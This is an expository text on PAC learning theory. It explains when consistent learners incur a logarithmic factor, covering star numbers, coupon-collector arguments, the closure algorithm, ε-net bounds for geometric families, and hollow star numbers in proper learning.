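No finite number of questions can identify every target in an infinite class, so an infinite class must have an infinite star number or an infinite Littlestone dimension. If its star number is finite, its Littlestone dimension is infinite, and by a 1978 result of Saharon Shelah the class contains arbitrarily long chains of thresholds. That is, for every k there are k points that can be ordered so that, for each j from 0 to k, some classifier in the class labels exactly the first j positive.

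## Sets of at most d points, where some consistent learners pay the log factor

If a class has an infinite star number, the error of some consistent learners includes a factor that grows with log n. This is easiest to see in a class with no geometry, made up of all hypotheses that mark at most d of N points positive and the rest negative, where each point has probability 1/N. The VC dimension is d, because the class can label any d points in every way but can't mark d + 1 points positive. On any k points it produces exactly C(k,0) + … + C(k,d) patterns, the most that the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows.

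Suppose the target marks no points, so every training label is negative. A hypothesis is then consistent if it marks only unseen points. After n examples, any given point is unseen with probability (1 − 1/N)^n, so on average about N·e^(−n/N) points are unseen. As long as at least d points are unseen, a consistent learner can mark d of them and have error d/N.

For N = 1,000 and d = 10, the numbers are:

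| Examples | Unseen points (average) | Average error when the learner marks up to 10 unseen points | d/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 135 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 4,000 | 18 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 6,000 | 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

The learner's error does not fall between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, and at 4,000 it is four times d/n. In general, about 2d points are still unseen at n = N·ln(N/2d), which is 3,912 here. The number of unseen points has a standard deviation of only about 4, so the learner almost certainly still finds ten of them. Its error is then d/N, which equals d·ln(N/2d)/n.

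The error falls quickly after that, so the worst N depends on n. For n = 10,000 and d = 10, N = 2,140 gives an error of 0.0047, which is nearly five times d/n and about two thirds of d·ln(n/d)/n. So the general bound for consistent learners has the right order for this class.

### The coupon collector

The logarithm comes from the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to see every one of N equally likely items. When k items are still missing, a draw produces a new one with probability k/N, so the average wait for the next new item is N/k draws, which grows as fewer items remain. With 1,000 items, the first 500 take about 690 draws on average and all 1,000 take about 7,490.

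The learner that marks unseen points has error below d/N only when fewer than d points are unseen. Seeing enough points takes N·(1/N + 1/(N−1) + … + 1/d) draws on average, or roughly N·ln(N/d). For N = 1,000 and d = 10, the sum is about 4,660.

Auer and Ortner proved that a learner that always returns a largest consistent set needs on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ. They use N = d/ε points, so that marking d points wrongly gives an error of exactly ε. They then use Chebyshev's inequality to show that, with probability above 1/2, more than d points remain unseen after N·ln(1/(16ε)) draws. For d = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is about 41,000 draws, compared with a ratio d/ε of 10,000, and the learner needs about 70,000 draws on average.

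### Every class with an infinite star number

The same argument works for any class that has large star sets. Suppose the target is a hypothesis in the class with a large star set around it. Each of K ≤ 1/ε rare points in the set has probability ε, and one further point of the set has the remaining probability. As long as a rare point is unseen, the hypothesis that differs from the target only at that point is consistent and has error ε. To rule out all of these hypotheses, the sample must include every rare point, which takes about ln(K)/ε draws.

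With this argument, Hanneke proved a lower bound for every class. For each n there are a distribution and a target for which, with probability greater than δ, the worst consistent hypothesis has error at least a constant times

(d + log(min(s, n)) + log(1/δ))/n,

where s is the star number. The terms d and log(1/δ) come from the lower bounds that hold for all learners.

The log factor can arise when learning intervals. Suppose 1,000 points on a line are equally likely and the target interval contains none of them. An interval containing just one unseen point is consistent with the sample and has error 0.001. Such an interval exists until every point has been drawn, which takes 7,490 draws on average, with a standard deviation below 1,300. With n = 7,490, that error is about 7.5/n.

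We saw earlier that every consistent learner has error of order at most d·log(min(s, n)/d)/n, where s is the star number, leaving δ aside. Together, the two bounds show that for a fixed class, the best guarantee that holds for all consistent learners is of order 1/n if the star number is finite and log(n)/n if it is infinite.

When the star number s is finite, the upper bound contains d·log(s/d) and the lower bound contains d + log(s). Hanneke notes that each bound is tight for some classes, and that Hanneke and Yang had constructed examples. The upper bound is tight for the sets of at most d out of s points, because a consistent learner can mislabel d points at once and, as in the coupon collector problem, each error can last until its point appears in the sample.

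An example for the lower bound has 10,000 ordinary points and 100 special ones. A hypothesis marks either one ordinary point and no special ones, or any subset of the special points and no ordinary ones. The VC dimension is 100 and the star number is about 10,000, so d·ln(s/d) is about 460 and d + ln(s) is about 109. If the target marks nothing, a consistent hypothesis can be wrong on one ordinary point, with an error of about ln(10,000)/n, or on several special points, with an error on the order of 100/n. It cannot do both, and it cannot be wrong on 100 ordinary points at once, so the worst error is on the order of 109/n. The VC dimension and the star number do not determine whether a hypothesis can be wrong on many of the separate points at once.

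### Marking only what the data force

In the class of sets of at most d points, a consistent learner can avoid the log factor by marking only the points that it has seen with a positive label. If the target marks nothing, this learner is always right. If the target marks d points, it errs only on those it has not yet seen. A point of probability p contributes p·(1 − p)^n to the average error, which is at most 1/(en) whatever p is. The average error is therefore at most

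d/(en),

or about 0.37·d/n, for every distribution and every target. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.00037, only about twice the floor of 0.00017 that we derived for all learners from d shattered points.

This learner is a case of the closure algorithm, which returns the smallest region in an intersection-closed class that contains all the positive examples. It labels a point positive only if every consistent hypothesis does. Swapping the two labels gives the same guarantees for classes closed under unions.

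Its output can fall slightly outside the class. For example, the intersection of all open intervals that contain the positive examples is a closed interval. Auer and Ortner show that adding all such intersections to an intersection-closed class does not change its VC dimension.

They also prove a good bound for many of these classes. A spanning set is a subset of the positive examples that leads the algorithm to the same region as all of them, and an intersection-closed class of VC dimension d always has one with at most d points. For rectangles in the plane, the four outermost positive points will do, as before. Auer and Ortner require in addition that we can choose the spanning sets consistently: if we delete one point from the data, the other points of the old spanning set must all belong to the new one. Under this condition,

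e·(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,500 examples, compared with 29,500 in the general bound for consistent learners.

The proof uses p extra examples, where p is about ln(1/δ). If the learner's error is above ε, it mislabels all p extra examples with probability above ε^p. So it is enough to show that a learner trained on n of n + p examples rarely mislabels all of the other p. With the n + p examples fixed, Auer and Ortner go through the positive ones in a particular order, each time taking the next point from the current spanning set, and record whether the learner's hypothesis labels it correctly. Every correctly labeled point belongs to the spanning set of the final region, so there are at most d of them, and there are exactly p mislabeled points. The hypothesis is therefore determined by a string of d + p symbols, p of which mark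 errors, and there are at most C(d+p, p) such strings. There are C(n+p, p) equally likely ways to choose which p examples to leave out. Dividing the number of strings by the number of choices, and then by ε^p, gives a failure probability of at most ((d+p)/(εn))^p, which is at most e^(−p) for the sample size above. No logarithm of 1/ε appears, because the number of strings does not depend on n.

Sets of at most d points and boxes with one corner at the origin satisfy the condition on spanning sets. Auer and Ortner constructed an artificial intersection-closed class with only four points that violates it, but they knew of no interesting one. In *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, Darnstädt (2014) settled an open question by proving that the closure algorithm is optimal for all intersection-closed classes. Hanneke gave a different proof with constants about 15 times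 smaller.

### Why a shrinking error region removes the logarithm

Hanneke's proof relies on the fact that the algorithm's error region never grows as data arrive. The algorithm mislabels a point exactly when the target labels it positive and some consistent hypothesis labels it negative, and new data never add consistent hypotheses.

The proof splits the sample in half, like the argument for a finite star number. If the error region has probability q after n/2 examples, about M = qn/2 of the remaining examples fall in it. Leaving δ aside, the double-sample bound applied within that region then gives a final error of at most

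(4d/n)·log₂(2eM/d).

Suppose the error after n/2 examples is at most 30·d/(n/2). Then M is at most 30d, the logarithm is at most log₂(60e) = 7.35, and the final error is at most 29.4·d/n. So the bound of 30 times d over the sample size also holds at n, and at every further doubling. We can start from the double-sample bound, which stays below 30·d/n until n is about 6,000·d.

Hanneke's complete proof also accounts for δ and for the random variation in M, which raises the constant from 30 to 68. Because at most d positive examples determine the algorithm's region, Hanneke can count possible spanning sets instead of patterns, which lowers the constant to the 21 given earlier. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the resulting bound is still slightly worse than the general bound, at 0.028 compared with 0.026. Auer and Ortner's bound, where it applies, gives 0.0035.

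The argument fails for the learner that marks ten unseen points. When a new example shows that one of its marks is wrong, it moves that mark to another unseen point, so its error region moves instead of shrinking.

Darnstädt considers only the target's positive region, since the closure algorithm makes no mistakes outside it. Inside that region, consistent hypotheses disagree exactly where the algorithm errs. Darnstädt divides the probability of this region of disagreement by the largest error of any consistent hypothesis, and shows that the logarithm of the ratio can replace the log factor in the bound for consistent learners. Here the ratio is 1. Darnstädt also points out that for intersection-closed classes, the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth reduces to the closure algorithm, so Warmuth's conjecture about that strategy is true for these classes, though false in general.

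### Choosing a consistent hypothesis at random

A learner that chooses uniformly at random among the consistent hypotheses does hardly better than one that marks as many unseen points as it can. With N = 1,000, d = 10 and a target that marks nothing, about 368 points are unseen after 1,000 examples. There are far more sets of ten unseen points than smaller sets, so about 97% of the consistent hypotheses mark all ten. After 3,912 examples, with 20 points unseen, a random consistent hypothesis still marks 8.5 of them on average, which gives an average error of 0.0085, compared with 0.01 for the learner that marks as many as it can. The error of random choice therefore has the same logarithmic factor, up to a constant factor, because most consistent hypotheses in this class have high error.

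In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Li (2026) also proves a lower bound for random ERM, for a problem where each example is a list of points and the learner must label the whole list correctly. In that problem the best learner needs no more examples for lists than for single points, up to a constant factor.

The logarithmic factor also depends on the size of the target. Suppose the target marks ten of the 1,000 points, as many as the class allows. After 3,912 examples, only 0.2 of these ten points are unseen on average. A consistent learner must mark the ones it has seen, so if j are unseen, it has at most j marks left to misplace, and its error is at most 2j/1,000. On average this is at most 0.0004, even for the worst consistent learner. With equally likely points, the logarithm comes from learning a target that is much simpler than the class allows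 with a learner that does not prefer simple hypotheses.

### One distribution, growing samples

In the lower bounds above, the distribution depends on n. For any fixed N, the error eventually falls far below d/n. In the last row of the table for N = 1,000, it is a twentieth of d/n. Practitioners usually collect more data from a single distribution, so it matters whether the logarithm can persist in that setting.

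A class with d = 1 is enough to make some consistent learners incur the log factor. Let each hypothesis label exactly one whole number positive and the rest negative. The numbers are divided into blocks t = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Block t contains 2^t numbers and has total probability 2^(−t), spread evenly, so each of its numbers has probability 4^(−t). All true labels are negative. No hypothesis is exactly right, but those that label a number in a late block positive have errors arbitrarily close to zero, so the problem counts as realizable.

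Seeing every number in block t takes about 4^t·ln(2^t) draws. At that sample size, some number in the block is still missing with probability about 63%, and a consistent learner that marks it has error 4^(−t), which equals ln(2^t)/n. Block 5 has 32 numbers, each with probability 1/1,024, and at n = 3,549 the error is 3.5/n. For block 10, at about 7.3 million examples, it is 6.9/n. The same happens with later blocks as n grows, so the factor keeps increasing and is about half of ln(n). At sample sizes between these, the error is also of order ln(n)/n.

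A learner that can use hypotheses outside the class avoids this by labelling everything negative until it sees a positive example. If the target labels a single number positive, and that number has probability p, the learner's average error after n examples is p·(1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially in n.

Hanneke and Xu use a condition on infinite sequences to separate the classes with the rate log(n)/n from those with the rate 1/n. Take an infinite sequence of points, labeled by the target and divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points. It is a star-eluder sequence if each block is a star set around the target, using only hypotheses that fit all the earlier blocks. A class has such a sequence when star sets of every size remain no matter how much data the learner has seen. In the class that marks one whole number, any infinite sequence of different numbers is a star-eluder sequence.

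An infinite class of finite VC dimension has the rate log(n)/n if it has a star-eluder sequence and 1/n otherwise. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any rate, however slow, some consistent learner does worse on some distribution.

Hanneke and Xu give an example of a class with an infinite star number but the rate 1/n. Its points come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each hypothesis labels positive one point of some block and every point of all earlier blocks. The kth block is a star set around any hypothesis from an earlier block, so there are star sets of every size. But a single negative example in block j rules out all hypotheses from later blocks, leaving only finitely many. If no negative example ever appears, the hypotheses behave like thresholds. In both cases the logarithm disappears once n is large enough for the given distribution.

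The dimension that matters for large samples can also be smaller than d. Suppose the class contains every hypothesis that labels ten special points arbitrarily and also marks exactly one whole number. Its VC dimension is 11. But for a fixed distribution, every special point with positive probability soon appears in the sample, and after that the learner only has to find the whole number. The learner's error is at most a constant times log(n)/n, without the factor of 11, plus a term that falls exponentially.

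In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) extended this analysis to imperfect labels, measuring the excess error over the best hypothesis in the class. ERM's rates in the two cases are as follows.

| Class | Perfect labels | Imperfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension, no star-eluder sequence | 1/n | faster than 1/√n |
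| Finite VC dimension, with a star-eluder sequence | log(n)/n | faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VC dimension | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

"Faster than 1/√n" means that for each distribution the excess error multiplied by √n tends to zero. Nothing stronger is true for all distributions, because for every rate even slightly faster than 1/√n, there is a distribution on which ERM does no better than that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. The uniform guarantee of 1/√n is therefore slightly loose for any fixed distribution, because with more data the hypotheses ERM might still choose differ less from some best hypothesis, and the differences between their mistake counts fluctuate less.

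In the column for imperfect labels, thresholds and single marked numbers are no longer in separate categories, because the worst distributions there have labels so close to 50–50 that a logarithm multiplying 1/n is too small to matter.

### Noise that makes every learner pay

The log factor reappears under Massart's noise condition, where h measures how far the labels are from coin tosses. Hanneke proved that under this condition the smallest excess error any learner can guarantee is of order 1/n if the star number is finite and of order log(n)/n if it is infinite. Massart and Nédélec had treated special cases in 2006. When the star number is infinite, the log factor applies to every learner, including the closure algorithm and learners that output classifiers outside the class, whereas with perfect labels only some consistent learners incur it.

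Label noise makes it harder to learn a set of at most d points. Let the target mark 10 of 1,000 equally likely points, chosen at random, and flip each label with probability 10%, so that h = 0.8. With perfect labels, one positive example is enough to identify a marked point. With noise, a positive label is more likely to be wrong than right, because there are 99 unmarked points for every marked one.

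Before any data, the odds that a given point is marked are 1 to 99. Each positive label multiplies the odds by 9, and each negative label divides them by 9. Two more positive labels than negative ones bring the odds to 81 to 99, still below even, so the best learner treats a point as marked only when its positive labels outnumber its negative ones by at least three. A marked point's lead of positive over negative labels grows by 0.8 on average with each appearance, so it takes nearly four appearances on average to reach three.

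After 4,000 examples, each point has appeared four times on average, but the number varies, and the best learner still misses about four of the ten marked points. With perfect labels, the closure algorithm would miss 0.2 of them on average. It would fail on the noisy data because the positive labels fall on more than 300 different points and no hypothesis in the class contains them all.

The learner needs a lead of about ln(N/d)/ln(9), which grows with the logarithm of the number of points. With a million points and the same ten marks, the positive labels must outnumber the negative ones by six, which takes about 7.5 appearances per point instead of 3.75. Until then, the learner can hardly do better than to mark nothing, which has excess error 0.8·d/N. Since the sample size is of order N·ln(N/d), the rate is again d·log(n/d)/n. Here the learner needs a logarithmic number of draws per point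 to distinguish real marks from accidental ones, rather than to find the last unseen points as in the coupon collector problem.

This is consistent with the agnostic bounds without a logarithm. In the example with 1,000 points, the best hypothesis has error L* = 0.1, and for n = 4,000 and d = 10 the term sqrt(L*·d/n) is 0.016. The best learner's excess error is about 0.003, so the smaller rate can include a logarithmic factor and still easily stay below the larger one.

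The size of the logarithmic factor also depends on how noisy the labels are. In general the base of the logarithm is (1 + h)/(1 − h), which is 9 for 10% noise and 999 when one label in a thousand is wrong. With so little noise, a single positive label is enough to identify a marked point among 1,000, and the learner does about as well as with perfect labels. The logarithm matters again only when there are more than about a thousand points for every marked one, because a single positive label is then more likely to be a mistake than a real mark.

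## Epsilon-nets: samples chosen by hand instead of at random

Random draws repeat points, as in the coupon collector's problem. A training set chosen by hand would avoid these repeats, so it might not need the extra logarithmic factor.

The error set of a hypothesis is the set of points where it disagrees with the target, and a hypothesis is consistent if its error set contains no training point. So every consistent hypothesis has error below ε exactly when every error set of probability at least ε contains a training point. In 1987 David Haussler and Emo Welzl called such a set of points an ε-net, for use in geometric algorithms. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy, 2017) explains the correspondence with learning. The error sets have the same VC dimension as the class, because comparing hypotheses with a fixed target only swaps the two labels at some points. Conversely,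 we can treat any family of sets as error sets by adding the empty set and making it the target.

In these terms, the general theorem for consistent learners is that a random sample of order (d/ε)·log(1/ε) points is very likely to be an ε-net. When the class contains all sets of at most 10 points out of 1,000 equally likely ones, the target is empty and ε = 0.01, any 991 points form a net. Collecting 991 distinct points at random takes about 4,660 draws on average, so in this class the log factor comes entirely from random sampling. For thresholds on a finite set of points, the nearest point on each side of the target threshold gives a two-point net for every ε. More generally, as Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy note, if the star number s is finite, some set of s points meets every error set.

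Choosing these points requires knowing the target, so nets are not a learning method. But we can compare the smallest net with a random sample to separate the part of the log factor due to random drawing from the part due to the class.

### Random families that need the logarithm

For every d ≥ 2, some classes need the logarithm even when we choose the points by hand. Komlós, Pach and Woeginger (1992), in *Almost Tight Bounds for ε-Nets*, proved that as ε shrinks, the smallest net that suffices for every family of VC dimension d has between

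(d − 2 + 2/(d+2))·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε) and d·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε)

points, ignoring lower-order terms. The leading constant is between 0.5 and 2 for d = 2, between 8.17 and 10 for d = 10, and between 98.02 and 100 for d = 100. A random sample reaches the upper limit. For d = 100 and the hardest families, choosing the points by hand therefore saves at most about 2%.

The upper limit comes from the double-sample argument with a much larger imaginary sample. With equal halves, the bound for a single pattern was 2^(−εn/2), or e^(−0.35·εn). If instead the n training points are a small part of a batch of T points, a hypothesis that is wrong on εT of them avoids all the training points with probability about (1 − n/T)^(εT), or e^(−εn). This is the same as for a single hypothesis fixed in advance. The cost is that the proof must count patterns on T points. With T = (d/ε)·ln²(1/ε), the larger count adds only a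 double logarithm, and

(d/ε)·(ln(1/ε) + 2·ln ln(1/ε) + 3)

random points are enough for small ε. The extra terms disappear slowly. At ε = 10^(−6) the bracket is 22.1, of which ln(1/ε) contributes 13.8.

To prove the lower bound, Komlós and colleagues choose the family of sets at random. They take N = K·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε) equally likely points, where K is a large constant. They include each set of exactly εN points independently with the same small probability, chosen so that the family has (1/ε)^(d−1+γ) sets on average. The number γ must be small enough to keep the VC dimension at d but large enough that no small group of points meets every set in the family.

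To shatter d + 1 points, the family needs a set that contains all of them and, for each point, a set that contains all the others but not that one. A random set contains d given points with probability about ε^d, so the family has on average about ε^(1−γ) sets that contain those d points. For all d + 1 points the average is ε^(2−γ). These events concern different sets, so they are independent, and the probability that the family shatters d + 1 given points is at most about

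ε^((d+1)(1−γ) + (2−γ)) = ε^(d+3−(d+2)γ).

There are at most N^(d+1) ways to choose the d + 1 points, which is (1/ε)^(d+1) up to logarithms. The average number of shattered sets of this size is therefore at most about ε^(2−(d+2)γ). This bound tends to zero if γ is below 2/(d+2), which is why that term appears in the theorem.

A candidate net of c·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε) points, with c slightly below d − 2 + γ, misses a random set of εN points with probability about ε^c. On average it therefore misses (1/ε)^(d−1+γ−c) sets of the family, and the probability that it meets every set is at most e raised to minus that average. There are about e^(constant·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε)) candidates. Because the exponent d−1+γ−c is slightly above 1, the average number of missed sets grows faster than (1/ε)·ln(1/ε), so for small ε the union bound over all candidates gives a tiny probability. With high probability, therefore,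 no candidate of this size is a net.

### VC dimension 1

Families of VC dimension 1 always have a net of about 1/ε points. Komlós and colleagues prove this by considering pairs of points and only the sets of probability at least ε. No pair can show all four patterns of membership in these sets. If some pair never shows the pattern "neither", each of these sets contains at least one of the two points, so the pair is a net.

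Otherwise, consider two points that lie together in some set. The patterns "both" and "neither" occur, so one of the two single-point patterns must be missing. One of the points then lies in every set that contains the other, and we can rank it higher. This ranking divides the points into separate groups, each with one top point (or several that always occur together). Every set lies within one group and contains that group's top point, so the top points form a net. Each group has probability at least ε, so there are at most 1/ε groups.

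A random sample may still need the logarithmic factor. If each of 1,000 equally likely points forms its own set and ε = 0.001, the net must contain all 1,000 points. Finding them all by random draws is the coupon collector's problem.

### Half-planes, lines and half-spaces

Sets with a simple geometric description often have small nets. Komlós and colleagues showed that, for points in the plane and half-planes, fewer than 2/ε + 1 points are enough, which is at most a point or two more than necessary. They start with all corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the points. Every half-plane that contains any of the points contains at least one of these corners. They then delete corners as long as the rest still form a net.

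For any corner that remains, the line through its two neighbours in the net cuts off a cap around the corner. A half-plane that contains the corner but no other net point can contain only points in this cap. The cap must have probability above ε, since otherwise we could have deleted the corner. When the net has at least four corners, no point lies in more than two caps, so the probabilities of the caps add up to at most 2. There are therefore fewer than 2/ε caps. At ε = 0.01, that means at most 199 points in the net.

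Jiří Matoušek, Raimund Seidel and Welzl showed in 1990 that half-spaces in three dimensions have nets of size O(1/ε). For the next two decades, many researchers expected every natural geometric family to have nets of size O(d/ε).

Alon refuted this in 2010 in *A non-linear lower bound for planar epsilon-nets*, using straight lines in the plane. He took a grid in many dimensions, with k points along each side, and projected it onto the plane so that certain lines contain exactly k projected points. By a theorem of Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson, if the dimension is large enough, any half of the grid contains all k points of one of these lines. A net that meets all these lines must therefore contain more than half of the points, which is k/2 times 1/ε. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no constant multiple of 1/ε is always enough, but the dimension needed grows so fast with k that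 the extra factor is tiny for any realistic ε.

Alon suggested that lines might need the full logarithm. Earlier work had reached its square root, up to smaller factors, and Hoshen and Samotij (2026) proved the full bound in *Optimal lower bounds for epsilon-nets for lines in the plane*. They keep each point of a square grid of N points with probability 1/2 and consider lines through about log N grid points. Some of these lines contain so few grid points that they lose all of them, and with positive probability such lines are still spread evenly over the grid. The lines that miss a given small candidate net are then also spread evenly, and it is extremely unlikely that all of them have few kept points. A union bound over candidates shows that every net contains a constant fraction of the N points, which is of order (1/ε)·log(1/ε) because ε is of order log(N)/N. An earlier version of the proof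 lost a factor of log log(1/ε). OpenAI's ChatGPT, asked for comments on a draft, suggested an averaging argument that removed this loss.

For half-spaces, the logarithmic factor first becomes necessary in four dimensions. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Size of Epsilon-Nets* (Pach and Tardos, 2013) constructs points in four dimensions for which every net has at least (1/9)·(1/ε)·log₂(1/ε) points. The construction begins in the plane with a square of side 2^k, which is tiled by rectangles of size 2^i by 2^(k−i) for each i from 0 to k. Keeping every second rectangle in each direction of each tiling leaves (k+3)·2^(k−2) rectangles in total. These rectangles serve as the points, and each location in the square determines the set of rectangles that contain it.

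For any selection of these rectangles, Pach and Tardos sort the unselected ones into at most 2^(k−1) groups. The rectangles in each group share a location that no selected rectangle covers. If the selection is a net for ε = 2^(−k), each group must contain less than a fraction ε of all the rectangles, so the groups together contain less than half of them. The net must therefore contain more than half of the rectangles, that is, more than (1/8)·(1/ε)·(log₂(1/ε) + 3).

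They then turn rectangles into points in four dimensions. The rectangle that spans x₁ to x₂ horizontally and y₁ to y₂ vertically becomes the point (x₁, 1/x₂, y₁, 1/y₂). The rectangle contains (a, b) exactly when this point lies in the box that runs from the origin to (a, 1/a, b, 1/b). After stretching the coordinates so that successive values differ by a factor of more than four, they can replace each box with a half-space without changing which of these points it contains. In *New Lower Bounds for epsilon-Nets*, Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach (2016) extended the construction to all higher dimensions, with a lower bound that grows in proportion to the dimension.

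### Counting only the small sets

Whether small nets exist depends more on how many patterns have only a few positive points than on the total number of patterns. Mustafa and Varadarajan (2017), in *Epsilon-approximations & epsilon-nets*, give these counts for many families. The table shows them for m points, leaving out constants, along with the number of points a net needs in the worst case.

| Sets | All patterns | Patterns with few positive points | Net size |
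|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | m² | m | 1/ε |
| Half-planes | m² | m | 1/ε |
| Half-spaces in three dimensions | m³ | m | 1/ε |
| Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane | m⁴ | m² | (1/ε)·log log(1/ε) |
| Lines in the plane | m² | m² | (1/ε)·log(1/ε) |
| Half-spaces in four dimensions | m⁴ | m² | (1/ε)·log(1/ε) |

Lines produce fewer patterns than half-spaces in three dimensions, but they need larger nets because almost all of their patterns are small. In general, if there are at most m·φ(m) small patterns, there is a net of size on the order of (1/ε)·log φ(1/ε), with the logarithm replaced by 1 if it is smaller than 1.

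The proof combines random sampling with points chosen by hand. Suppose all the sets have probability about ε. We choose as many of them as possible that differ substantially from one another, and call these the representatives. By a version of Haussler's bound for small sets, there are about (1/ε)·φ(1/ε) representatives, and every other set shares a fixed fraction of its probability with one of them. So we only need points inside each representative that hit every set filling a fixed fraction of it, and a constant number of well-chosen points per representative is enough.

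A random sample of order (1/ε)·log φ(1/ε) puts about log φ(1/ε) points in each representative and fails in a given one with probability about 1/φ(1/ε). It therefore fails in only about 1/ε representatives, and we can add a few points by hand to each of those. Without the added points, the sample would have to succeed in every representative at once, which can require log(1/ε) points in each. For half-planes φ is constant, so the sample size and the number of added points are both of order 1/ε.

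Rectangles show that the count of small patterns does not fully determine how small a net can be. Boris Aronov, Esther Ezra and Micha Sharir cut each rectangle along one of a fixed system of vertical lines and kept the piece with more points. These pieces have far fewer small patterns, with φ of order log m. An ε/2-net for the pieces is also an ε-net for the original rectangles, which gives the double logarithm in the table. Pach and Tardos proved that the double logarithm is necessary.

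Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy instead use the local count from the chaining argument. Let D be the largest number of error sets, over all r ≥ ε, that have probability at most 2r and differ pairwise with probability at least r. If D is at least e/ε, there is a net of order

(1/ε)·(d + ln(ε·D)).

For half-planes and intervals, D is at most of order 1/ε, so the logarithm is a constant. But all six families in the table have infinite star numbers, so random samples still need the full log factor for some distributions.

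Nets can be much smaller than 1/ε when the disagreement coefficient θ stays bounded for the given distribution and target. Error sets with probability between r and 2r then all lie in a region of probability at most 2θr, and each fills at least a fraction 1/(2θ) of it. The number of random points from that region needed to hit all these sets therefore depends only on d and θ. Repeating this for r = ε, 2ε, 4ε and so on gives a net of order log(1/ε) for fixed d and θ. Ordinary random sampling needs about 1/ε draws to hit even one set of probability ε.

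A chosen net can also be smaller than a random one when a margin is allowed. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, consider points in a unit ball of any dimension and require only that each half-space containing a fraction ε of the points come within distance η of the net. If the net's points may lie anywhere in the space, a net of order 1/(ε·η²) exists, with no logarithmic factor. An independent random sample of the original points can still need that factor.

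### What a missing net implies for learners

If the training points are not an ε-net, some hypothesis fits them all and has error at least ε. A lower bound on the size of ε-nets is therefore also a lower bound on the number of examples the worst consistent learner needs to get error below ε, even with the best possible training set. The bound does not apply to learners that choose a better hypothesis or return a function outside the class.

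In the random families of Komlós and colleagues with d = 2, no set of nearly 0.5·(1/ε)·ln(1/ε) points is an ε-net. But after that many random examples, the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has an average error of at most about 4ε/ln(1/ε) for every target, which becomes arbitrarily small compared with ε as ε shrinks.

Even a consistent learner that returns a member of the class can avoid the log factor when no small net exists. Pach and Tardos also proved their lower bound for boxes in four dimensions with one corner at the origin. If the target box contains none of the points, some consistent box can have error ε unless the sample has order (1/ε)·log(1/ε) points. But these boxes satisfy Auer and Ortner's condition on spanning sets, so the learner that returns the smallest consistent box needs only e·(4 + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples.

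## Sets of exactly d points, where every learner confined to the class pays

For sets of at most d points, a consistent learner can avoid the log factor by labeling positive only the points it has seen labeled positive. When every set has exactly d points, a proper learner loses this option, because every hypothesis it may return labels d points positive.

Suppose there are N + d points and each hypothesis marks exactly d of them positive. The VC dimension is still d, provided N is at least d. Let the target's d points have probability zero and the other N points have probability 1/N each. Every example is then negative, and after n examples the unseen points are the target's d points and some number U of the others. The learner cannot tell which are which. If we choose the target at random, each unseen point that the learner marks is wrong with probability U/(U + d). Marking a seen point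 is always wrong, so the learner gains nothing by giving up consistency. While U is at least d, at least half of the learner's d marks are therefore wrong on average.

For d = 1 and N = 1,000, about 7 of the 1,000 points are unseen after n = 5,000 examples. Adding the target's point makes 8 candidates, and the learner picks a wrong one about 85% of the time, averaged over the random number of unseen points. Its average error is 0.00085, which is 4.3 times d/n. For d = 10 and n = 3,912, about 20 of the 1,000 points are unseen and about two thirds of the learner's marks are wrong, so the error is 0.0066, compared with 0.0026 for d/n. The learner can identify the target only when nearly all N points have appeared, which takes about N·ln(N/d) draws by the coupon collector's count.

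An improper learner can return the empty set here, which has zero error. The learner does not need to know the distribution to do this, because the guarantee for marking only points seen with a positive label also covers every target with exactly d points.

The zero probabilities are a convenience. If the target's point had probability one in a billion, 5,000 examples would still almost never include it.

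This class is a subset of the class of sets of at most d points, so removing hypotheses has made the problem harder for proper learners. It cannot make the problem harder for an improper learner, which can keep using its method for the larger class. A proper learner does worse because the removed hypotheses were the safe ones to return.

### Labellings that the class just misses

In *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues identified the property of a class that causes this problem. A finite set of labelled points is a hollow star set if no hypothesis in the class produces its labelling, but flipping the label of any single point gives a labelling that some hypothesis does produce. The hollow star number is the size of the largest hollow star set, or infinity if their sizes are unbounded. The star number is defined the same way, except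 that some hypothesis in the class must produce the original labelling.

With d = 1 and 1,001 points, the all-negative labelling is such a centre, because flipping any one label gives a hypothesis in the class. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) confirms that when each hypothesis marks a single point, the hollow star number equals the number of points.

| Class | VC dimension | Star number | Hollow star number |
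|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intervals | 2 | infinite | 3 |
| Half-planes | 3 | infinite | 4 |
| Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane | 4 | infinite | 3 |
| At most 10 of 1,010 points | 10 | 1,010 | 11 |
| Exactly 10 of 1,010 points | 10 | 1,008 | 1,001 |

For intervals, the largest hollow star set is a negative point between two positive ones. For half-planes, one example is the three corners of a triangle, all positive, with a negative point in the middle. For half-spaces in p dimensions, the largest such set has p + 2 points, which is d + 1, and for intersection-closed classes it has at most d + 1. Rectangles stay below that limit because any negative point inside the smallest rectangle around the positive points is also inside the smallest rectangle around some two of them.

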